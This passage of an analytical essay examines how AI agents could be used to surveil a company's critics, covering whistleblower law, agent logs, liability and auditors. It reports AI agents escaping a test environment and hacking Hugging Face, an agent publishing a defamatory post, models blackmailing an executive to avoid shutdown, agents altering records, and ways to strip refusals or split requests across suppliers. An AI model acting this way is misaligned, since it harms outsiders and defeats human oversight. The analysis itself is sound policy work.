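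In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently. The incident also seems to have changed the company's politics. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, the state's AI safety law, which it had previously opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer had earlier said, however, that the company only commented on the bill.

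Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's own investigation of the break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, sets out what each of them says happened:

- Korbak says OpenAI gave the reason orally, not in writing, and that it was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
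- Wang says OpenAI told her she had accessed an executive's email. According to her, the company had given her this access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked.
- Balesni believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

In a joint letter on 8 October, they denied leaking concerns to a news site about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. They also wrote that colleagues were now afraid to speak, and that the company might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access.

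OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

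Outsiders cannot yet tell which account is right. A company that holds dangerous technical secrets needs rules about who may share them, and reading an executive's email without permission would be serious at almost any company. But OpenAI has not publicly identified a specific breach, and Wang says she had permission. There is also no public evidence that the company spied on the three beyond investigating them as employees. Even if the dismissals were justified, they may discourage others, because colleagues who don't know which rule, if any, Korbak broke can't know how to talk to an auditor safely.

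#### Whistleblower law

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has prohibited developers of the most advanced AI models from punishing covered employees who report a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments reduced the number of people protected. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors and most other staff.

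The European Union's whistleblower directive protects a much wider group, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. They can report breaches of many EU laws, and since August 2026 these have included the AI Act. An employer that punishes someone who made a report has to prove it had another reason. The directive also allows people to go to the press in some circumstances, for example if the authorities fail to act on a report.

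In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report serious dangers from AI, even when those dangers break no law, and employers could not make people sign this protection away. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to expand the current proposals, stressing how hard it is to prove retaliation. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She denies this, and almost nobody outside the company can check the reason for her dismissal.

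These laws would do little for someone who exposes surveillance of critics. Suppose an analyst at an AI company learns that her team is secretly compiling files on campaigners from their public posts. In California, SB 53 would not protect her, because the files don't threaten 50 lives. The state's general whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, but compiling the files may well be legal. In Europe, a secret file would probably break data protection law, as Monsanto's did, so the directive would protect her. A sensible addition to the US federal proposals on AI whistleblowers would be to protect people who report the use of AI to monitor critics.

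### Fewer witnesses, more records

AI could remove the need for most of the people who might expose an operation. An AI agent can search for information, write the reports and draft the messages, leaving perhaps only an executive and a security manager who know about the operation. If each has a 2 per cent chance of exposing it, the combined chance is about 4 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for Beckett Brown's 22 employees. Those two would also be the ones who ordered the work, and they have the most to lose by talking. Some AI systems may refuse such work, but the company can try another model.

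However, the known cases suggest that losing junior staff may matter less than these figures imply. Dodd was an investor, Perkins a director and Wainwright a manager, and only TigerSwan's leaker was a contractor working for the firm. The two Berico analysts, who were closer to the work, said nothing. AI will not replace investors and directors soon, but it may leave them less evidence to find. Dodd learned what his firm had done from boxes of paper its staff had produced for each other and for clients.

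AI agents can leave better records than those boxes contained. Companies often log every instruction an agent receives, search it runs and message it sends. Ian Kerr, who ran the construction blacklist, gave his answers by telephone. If an agent had done his job, its log might show who asked about which worker, when, and what the company then decided. Such a log could also help in the case over the hacking of Exxon's critics, which has been held up because prosecutors have no direct messages showing who gave Azari the targets' names.

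Courts can demand these records. In 2025 a judge hearing copyright claims against OpenAI ordered it to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, and later to hand over 20 million of them with identifying details removed. Outside investigators can also learn a lot from them. METR found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had communicated through a message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. It could also study the agents' reasoning, which no human had seen as it happened.

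But METR could do this only because OpenAI had disclosed the break-in and invited it to investigate. Logs can't replace a person who contacts a reporter or feels guilty about how a company spent their money. Somebody has to suspect that an operation exists before a court can order its records, and in the past a person often raised that suspicion. AI therefore probably makes an operation harder to discover but easier to prove once somebody has discovered it.

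A company can also avoid leaving useful records. It can run an open-weight model on its own computers with logging switched off, so that no AI provider has a record either. It can have its law firm operate the agent and claim that the results are confidential legal work. American courts can penalise a company for destroying evidence, but the duty to keep it normally starts only when the company should expect a lawsuit. If nobody knows about the surveillance, the company can delete the logs on a routine schedule.

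The EU's AI Act will require employers that use high-risk systems to keep the systems' logs for at least six months. That would help a worker who complains soon after losing a job, but Greenpeace learned about Beckett Brown eight years too late for such a rule to help. When an agent investigates named people, lawmakers could require companies to keep its logs for much longer, perhaps ten years. But those logs would themselves be files on critics, which the company would be legally required to keep. An independent body could hold them instead and release them only to a court, a regulator or the people they concern.

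## Companies in which AI makes the decisions

In every operation on record, a person decided to watch a critic. AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with tools such as web search, email and code, could make that decision themselves. A company might then spy on campaigners without anyone there choosing to.

### What a company can delegate

A company can hand over three parts of a decision to AI:

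- It delegates *execution* if people choose the act and AI carries it out. A manager asks for a file on a named campaigner, and a model writes it.
- It delegates *means* if people set a goal and AI chooses how to reach it. A manager asks for faster planning approval, and agents decide whom to research and whom to contact.
- It delegates *goals* if AI also shapes what the company is trying to achieve, for example by drafting targets that directors approve without much thought.

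A company that uses AI only to carry out decisions still makes those decisions itself. It becomes an *AI-directed firm* when AI decides how to do much of its work and few people review each decision, and more so if AI also shapes its goals. The extent can vary within a company, which may let AI agents run its advertising while its lawyers approve every letter.

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In September 2026 it estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from 1 per cent in March, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). On the scale Anthropic used, AI leads a task if it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while people supervise, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains. People therefore choose the goal and delegate to Claude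 how to reach it. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

To produce the estimate, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into categories. Claude then analyzed how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had taken over. The exact percentage is uncertain because a Claude model was rating the work of Claude models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, conducted a review inside the company between August and October. According to a summary by Globaia, METR found that AI mainly helped researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions alone to the most important parts of model training.

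Anthropic has not delegated its research goals to Claude. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* reports that, according to the company, Claude has not yet shown the judgement to choose which problems matter most. In one test, Anthropic showed a model records of research sessions up to the point where the researcher took a wrong turn, and the model picked a better next step 64 per cent of the time. The test used only moments when a researcher had made a mistake, so the result doesn't mean that the model usually chooses better than researchers do.

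All these figures describe research, not the security, legal and communications departments that deal with critics. AI developers have probably also delegated more to AI than most companies have. A construction company or a retailer in late 2026 is more likely to delegate execution and let agents choose the means in a few departments.

The figures on supervision may matter more for critics. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Software checked each action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 that month. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and staff read about 50 of those, or about one in 2,000. If the software does not rank a file on a campaigner as dangerous, probably nobody at such a company will see it.

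### The loyal-workforce argument

People who carry out orders can also refuse them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, argue that AI could remove this limit on people in power. Their argument has four premises:

1. Leaders depend on many other people to carry out their orders.
2. Those people sometimes refuse orders they consider wrong or illegal, which limits what leaders can do.
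3. Advanced AI will be able to do those people's jobs.
4. Leaders could make AI workers obey them where people would refuse.

If all four premises are true, a leader could seize power with the cooperation of very few people. The argument is about soldiers and civil servants, and its premises don't all apply equally well to companies.

#### The need for cooperation

Spying on a company's critics takes far fewer people than seizing a capital by force. Ian Kerr checked names for much of the British construction industry from one small office, and seven people were convicted over eBay's harassment campaign. A determined executive can usually find that many willing people, or hire a firm that already employs them, so replacing them with software removes a smaller obstacle than replacing an army would. Software matters more for work that would otherwise take hundreds of people, such as profiling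 everyone in the country who objects to a company's plans.

#### Refusal

Employees' objections seldom stopped the known operations. David Queen warned his colleagues at Beckett Brown that searching rubbish might be illegal, and the searches continued. But the record leaves out companies that dropped their plans because employees refused, so it doesn't show how often objections worked.

#### Replacing the workers

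This premise is stronger for companies than for coups. Davidson and colleagues assume AI that surpasses the best human experts and can control robots in place of soldiers. A company can use existing AI to read posts, identify their authors and draft messages. It would still need people to follow a car or attend a meeting in a village hall.

#### Obedience

Davidson and colleagues do not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default, because there will be pressure to make them follow laws and ethical norms. However, they describe how that pressure could fail at an AI company that builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. In their scenario, some engineers ask for ethical limits, but managers argue successfully that these would reduce productivity.

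An AI workforce that obeys the law would protect critics only where the law already does. It would compile files on American campaigners from their public posts, because doing so is mostly legal. A human engineer might refuse because it seemed wrong, or do it and later tell a reporter.

Most companies rent their models and have limited control over how the supplier trains them, whereas an AI developer can train its own. Davidson and colleagues also warn that a developer's chief executive could demand unrestricted and unmonitored access to its best systems, citing reasons such as productivity. The argument is therefore most worrying when applied to AI developers and their critics.

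A successful coup could bring courts, regulators and newspapers under its control, but a company with a perfectly obedient workforce would still face them. For companies, the argument supports the narrower conclusion that AI could remove the employees who say no, but that outsiders could still stop the company if they found out what it was doing.

### An agent attacks a software maintainer

Besides the danger of an agent's loyalty to a leader, an agent may also act against someone when nobody has asked it to. This apparently happened in February 2026 to Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts.

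An AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small change meant to make matplotlib faster. Shambaugh rejected it because the project requires a person to be involved in new contributions and he had reserved this task for beginners who wanted to learn. Willison (2026) reported on 12 February that the agent responded with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. The agent had researched him to write the post of about 1,100 words, and some of what it published was made up.

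The post persuaded some readers. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of blog posts, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to the agent's post. This is his impression, not a survey result. The attack did not get the agent's code accepted, and the agent later published an apology.

#### The operator's account

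The agent's operator came forward anonymously some days later and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. They said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication. When the agent reported other people's comments, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew criticism, the operator told the agent to "act more professional" but left it running for six days.

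The agent's character came from a text file called a "soul" document, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down." The file contained nothing about harming people, and Shambaugh found no sign of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when "Don't stand down" was added, so the agent may have written that line itself. If so, the operator had let the agent set some of its own goals as well as choose how to pursue them, perhaps without noticing.

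Shambaugh puts the odds at 75 per cent that the agent acted without instructions, 20 per cent that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5 per cent that a person was pretending to be an AI. His best evidence is the agent's activity record, which he compiled with a reader's help. The agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours into that period. This makes it very likely that software was doing the work, but the operator could have sent it an instruction at any time. The operator's statement is also weak evidence, because nobody can verify it and its author had a reason to play down their role.

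Shambaugh could turn down the agent's work, as a planning officer or safety inspector can turn down a company's, though the case involved no company and he was not campaigning against anyone. The operator's instructions resembled those of a busy manager who wants results and not questions. By the operator's account, nobody expressed hostility to Shambaugh before the agent attacked him, whereas eBay's communications chief said that Ina Steiner needed to get "burned down", and the security team then harassed her.

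### The blackmail experiments

Anthropic had tested for this kind of behaviour in 2025. In one experiment, its researchers told a model that it was "Alex", an AI system with access to all of a fictional company's email. The model could learn from the messages that an executive who planned to shut it down later that day was having an affair. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96 of 100 runs.

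Other companies' models behaved similarly. Fortune (2025) gives rates of 96 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a room running out of oxygen, and models often let him die by stopping the emergency alert.

Anthropic itself called that scenario "extremely contrived". NDTV pointed out that the models had only two options. A real agent could complain to another manager, ask for a delay or do nothing, and an experiment that removes such choices will produce more blackmail than a real office would. The rates therefore show what 2025 models could do when their options were restricted, but are a poor guide to how often an agent would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

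#### Newer models

According to The Jerusalem Post, every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on this test, with no blackmail. In one effective method, Anthropic trained a model on a small set of conversations in which an AI system advised people on their own ethical dilemmas. The rate of harmful behaviour fell to zero, though the training included no examples of an agent using tools.

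Passing a well-known test is limited evidence of good behavior, because a developer can train a model on similar scenarios. Claw Times reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored close to zero for misbehavior after such training, but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes an independent repeat of two of the 2025 scenarios with models from several companies. Every model refused to leak files to a competitor, and none clearly went through with blackmail, although some answers were cut off. The study concludes that researchers now need harder, less widely known scenarios.

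Anthropic has since looked for failures in a broader range of simulated workplaces and found agents altering records and hiding a change to computer code. These failures are less dramatic than blackmail but more relevant to oversight, which depends on accurate records.

Critics have more to fear from an AI agent that goes too far in serving a company than from one that turns against it, as the agent in the blackmail test did. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) reports simulations in which AI agents covered up fraud and violent crime. Training an agent not to threaten its employer's executives may not stop it from harming outsiders on their behalf.

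### A thought experiment about permits

Suppose a company wants to build a data center in a rural county. About 400 residents have objected, many of them under false names on a local forum, and each month of delay costs the company $2 million. It uses AI agents to deal with the application, and the agents compile profiles of the objectors that cover who leads them, who pays for their lawyer and who might change sides. This could come about in three ways:

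- With execution delegated, a vice-president orders the profiles and the agents produce them.
- With means delegated, the vice-president tells the agents to shorten permit delays. They find that organised opposition is the best predictor of a long delay, and start profiling the organisers.
- With goals delegated, the agents review the company's plans and propose a new target of reducing opposition wherever it may want to build. The directors approve it as one of 60 items in a planning document.

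#### Cost

Profiling all 400 residents would cost at most $1,600, since identifying the person behind an account now costs $1 to $4. The company loses that much in about 35 minutes of delay, so cost would not stop it in any version.

Delegating decisions to AI agents also removes the need for a person to think of spying and decide that it is worth the trouble. A vice-president with many other problems may never do so. An agent looking for ways to save a month on a project will consider many options and could try any that look useful. If the agents also set the target, they could start before the company has chosen a site. Profiling 500,000 adults across 50 counties would cost up to $2 million, which is what a one-month delay on a single project would cost.

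#### Law

Collecting the residents' public posts would be mostly lawful in the United States, whoever decided to do it. In Europe, keeping the files secret would probably break data protection law in all three versions.

The versions differ more if the agents break into an account. Suppose they guess the password of the residents' treasurer and read the group's correspondence with its lawyer. If the vice-president ordered this, a prosecutor can try to prove it using the order, but no such order exists if the vice-president asked only for shorter delays. If the agents also drafted the target, even the reason for wanting the correspondence may not have come from a person.

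#### Leaks

When the vice-president orders the profiles, at least one person knows about them and has a strong reason to keep quiet. But if the agents choose the means, the vice-president may see only a forecast that the permit will now take nine months instead of 14. Somebody would have to read the agents' logs to find the details.

The person who discovers the profiling might be an engineer investigating an unexpected bill. The engineer did not order the profiling and would not go to prison for it, so reporting it would be easier than it was for the people on eBay's security team. Although delegating the profiling to AI agents makes it less likely that anyone knows about it, someone who finds out may therefore be more likely to speak up. This advantage shrinks if the agents also decide what goes into the reports that people read.

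#### Public exposure

Newspapers and legislators could ask the vice-president to explain an order to profile critics. Without such an order, the company could truthfully say that nobody had told the agents to profile anyone. It could then blame its supplier and add a line to the agents' instructions without dismissing anyone. Some people might be angrier that a machine had done it, but anger has more effect when it is directed at someone who could lose their job.

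A company should be able to use this excuse only once. After the first discovery, it knows that its agents may resort to profiling when they are asked to shorten delays. If it gives them the same goal again without forbidding the profiling or checking for it, it has accepted the risk. Other companies that read about the case would also know about the risk.

When a company delegates its goals to AI agents, exposing its surveillance of critics works only if the directors can still change those goals and are willing to. They may hesitate if the agents run so much of the company that nobody else understands how the projects fit together.

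### Who is liable when nobody gave the order

The treasurer whose email the agents read could sue the company. An employer normally has to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it did not order them. This rule does not fit AI agents exactly, because under traditional American agency law only persons can be agents, and a computer program is a tool of whoever uses it.

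Companies have nevertheless had little success in blaming their software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about fares. Since January 2026 California has barred anyone who develops or uses AI from arguing in their defense in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm.

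#### Proof of intent

Intent is a greater obstacle, especially in criminal cases. The main American laws against hacking, wiretapping and obtaining phone records by deceit apply to people who act intentionally or knowingly. Courts normally convict a company of such a crime because an employee committed it at least partly for the company's benefit. If AI agents opened the treasurer's email without any employee's knowledge, there may be no such employee.

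Prosecutors could try to show *wilful blindness*, meaning that a manager believed there was probably a crime and deliberately avoided finding out. This would be hard to prove against a vice-president who never opened the logs. Suppose prosecutors can prove intent in half of the cases where a manager gave an order, but in only one in 20 where AI agents chose the act. The penalty in the second kind of case would have to be ten times as large to deter the company equally.

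#### Two proposals

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that the law should judge the people and companies that use AI programs by objective standards instead of looking for intentions in the programs. A court could ask whether a company took reasonable care, or presume that it intended the foreseeable results of what its software did. On this view, a company that gives a job to software should owe the public at least as much care as if it had given the job to a person.

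If courts took this approach, the data center company could not defeat a claim by showing that nobody meant to read the treasurer's email. The approach suits damages and fines better than prison, because it would be unjust to imprison a manager for something the manager neither did nor knew about. But as a company delegates more to AI, the threat of prison can deter fewer people.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to refuse to break the law, even when instructed to. Otherwise, they warn, companies and governments could use "AI henchmen" that break the law for them without hesitation. They also suggest that the law could place duties directly on AI agents without giving them the rights of a person.

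An agent built this way would not open the treasurer's email, so nobody would need to prove intent afterwards. It would have to recognise which law applies, which is difficult when the rules on recording a conversation or using personal data vary from place to place. Neither proposal would stop the agents from using public posts to profile residents where that is legal, so lawmakers would have to restrict that separately.

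### Models that refuse

Software that replaces employees who might have objected could also refuse some requests. Shambaugh notes that ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write an attack like the one on him when someone asks them directly on their own websites. But MJ Rathbun, which ran on models from several suppliers, did write the attack on him.

A model can refuse a harmful task only if it recognises the harm. An agent asked to "summarise stakeholder concerns in the county" would have little reason to refuse, and another agent could then rank the stakeholders by influence. Each request looks like ordinary office work, and the harm is apparent only to someone who sees them together.

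A model's refusal also has less effect than a person's. An employee who refuses to spy on residents may warn them, resign or speak to a newspaper. A model that refuses usually does nothing further, and the company can reword the request or try another model.

Developers could let models report suspected wrongdoing to a regulator, but even a low error rate would produce many false accusations. If agents at a company make a billion decisions a month, as Anthropic's did in August, and wrongly report one in a million, they will make 1,000 false accusations a month. A model could more safely report to an independent person inside the company, though that gives critics less protection if the company's leaders are at fault.

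### Suppliers' usage limits

An AI supplier sees requests from many customers and can cut off those that break its terms. If those terms banned profiling critics, the ban would apply even where such profiling is legal. In early 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department tested how well a supplier's limits of this kind hold against a powerful customer.

The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic did not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department said that mass domestic surveillance was illegal and that it had no interest in it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the government could legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and that AI could combine these into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Companies can also buy such records about their critics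 and use AI to combine them.

Anthropic refused to change its terms. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department moved to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department almost immediately. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures against it.

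The dispute shows that a supplier may keep to a limit even when doing so harms it considerably, and that a customer can look for another supplier when one refuses. A data center company has much less power over Anthropic than the US government does, but its AI supplier also has less reason to examine what the company is doing. AI suppliers need data centers, so the supplier may even benefit if the company gets its permit faster.

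A customer can also spread its work across suppliers. Rathbun's operator switched between several so that none of them had "the full picture of what this AI was doing". If one supplier's model collects residents' posts, another's identifies the authors and a third's drafts letters to their employers, each supplier may see too little to object.

Usage limits restrain AI developers least, because a developer that wanted to profile its own critics would have to enforce its terms against itself. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that no rules appeared to govern AI companies' internal use of their most advanced systems. They recommended policies on who may use these systems and for what, a board and a team to supervise that use, and disclosure of important information to selected government agencies. Their main concerns were loss of control over AI and a hidden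 build-up of power, but the same policies could also forbid research on named critics unless someone outside the security department had approved it.

### Outside auditors

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have voluntarily promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and form internal safety teams (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January.

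An auditor with access to the logs of all of a company's agents could look for surveillance that a supplier or a single model would miss. It could search the logs for the names of journalists, campaigners and former employees, and ask why an agent was researching them. But it will do so only if the standards or its contract require it. An auditor hired to check for dangerous capabilities could approve a company's controls without asking whether its agents were researching critics.

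Access also does not guarantee that the public will learn what an auditor finds. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but kept the right to remove non-public information from the published report. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this was to protect confidential information that could help other developers.

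That is a reasonable concern about research methods, and METR had secured the right to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material. A company could similarly argue that a file on its critics is confidential security information. To keep the company from hiding the file, a contract could let the auditor notify the people in it, whatever the company removes from the report.

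Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to go further and embed evaluators from several organisations inside the company. The evaluators would have similar access to the company's own risk assessment teams and would report incidents. Evaluators who work in the building every week are more likely to hear about something strange than an auditor who visits once a year, but they may also become reluctant to embarrass colleagues.

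### Open-weight models

Refusals and usage limits work only if the company uses a model that somebody else controls. Shambaugh points out that safeguards at the major AI companies don't affect open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

A company that runs such a model can also remove its refusals. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models and found that each one's refusals depended largely on one pattern in its internal activity. When they suppressed that pattern, the models answered harmful requests they had previously refused and lost little of their other ability. Newer models may resist this method better, but anyone with the weights can keep trying or retrain the model on examples of obedience.

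Running a model in-house takes staff and hardware, and the best closed models may do the work better. These drawbacks will deter some companies, but open-weight models were already among the best at identifying people in Wen and Li's tests.

Open-weight models do not defeat this check in the same way, because an auditor could still inspect a company's own computers. But the data center company in the thought experiment has not promised to hire an auditor, and neither have most other companies. For them, lawmakers could require anyone who runs agents to keep a list of the goals they have set and name a person responsible for each. The vice-president would then have to sign for the instruction to shorten permit delays, and would have a personal reason to ask how the agents were shortening them.
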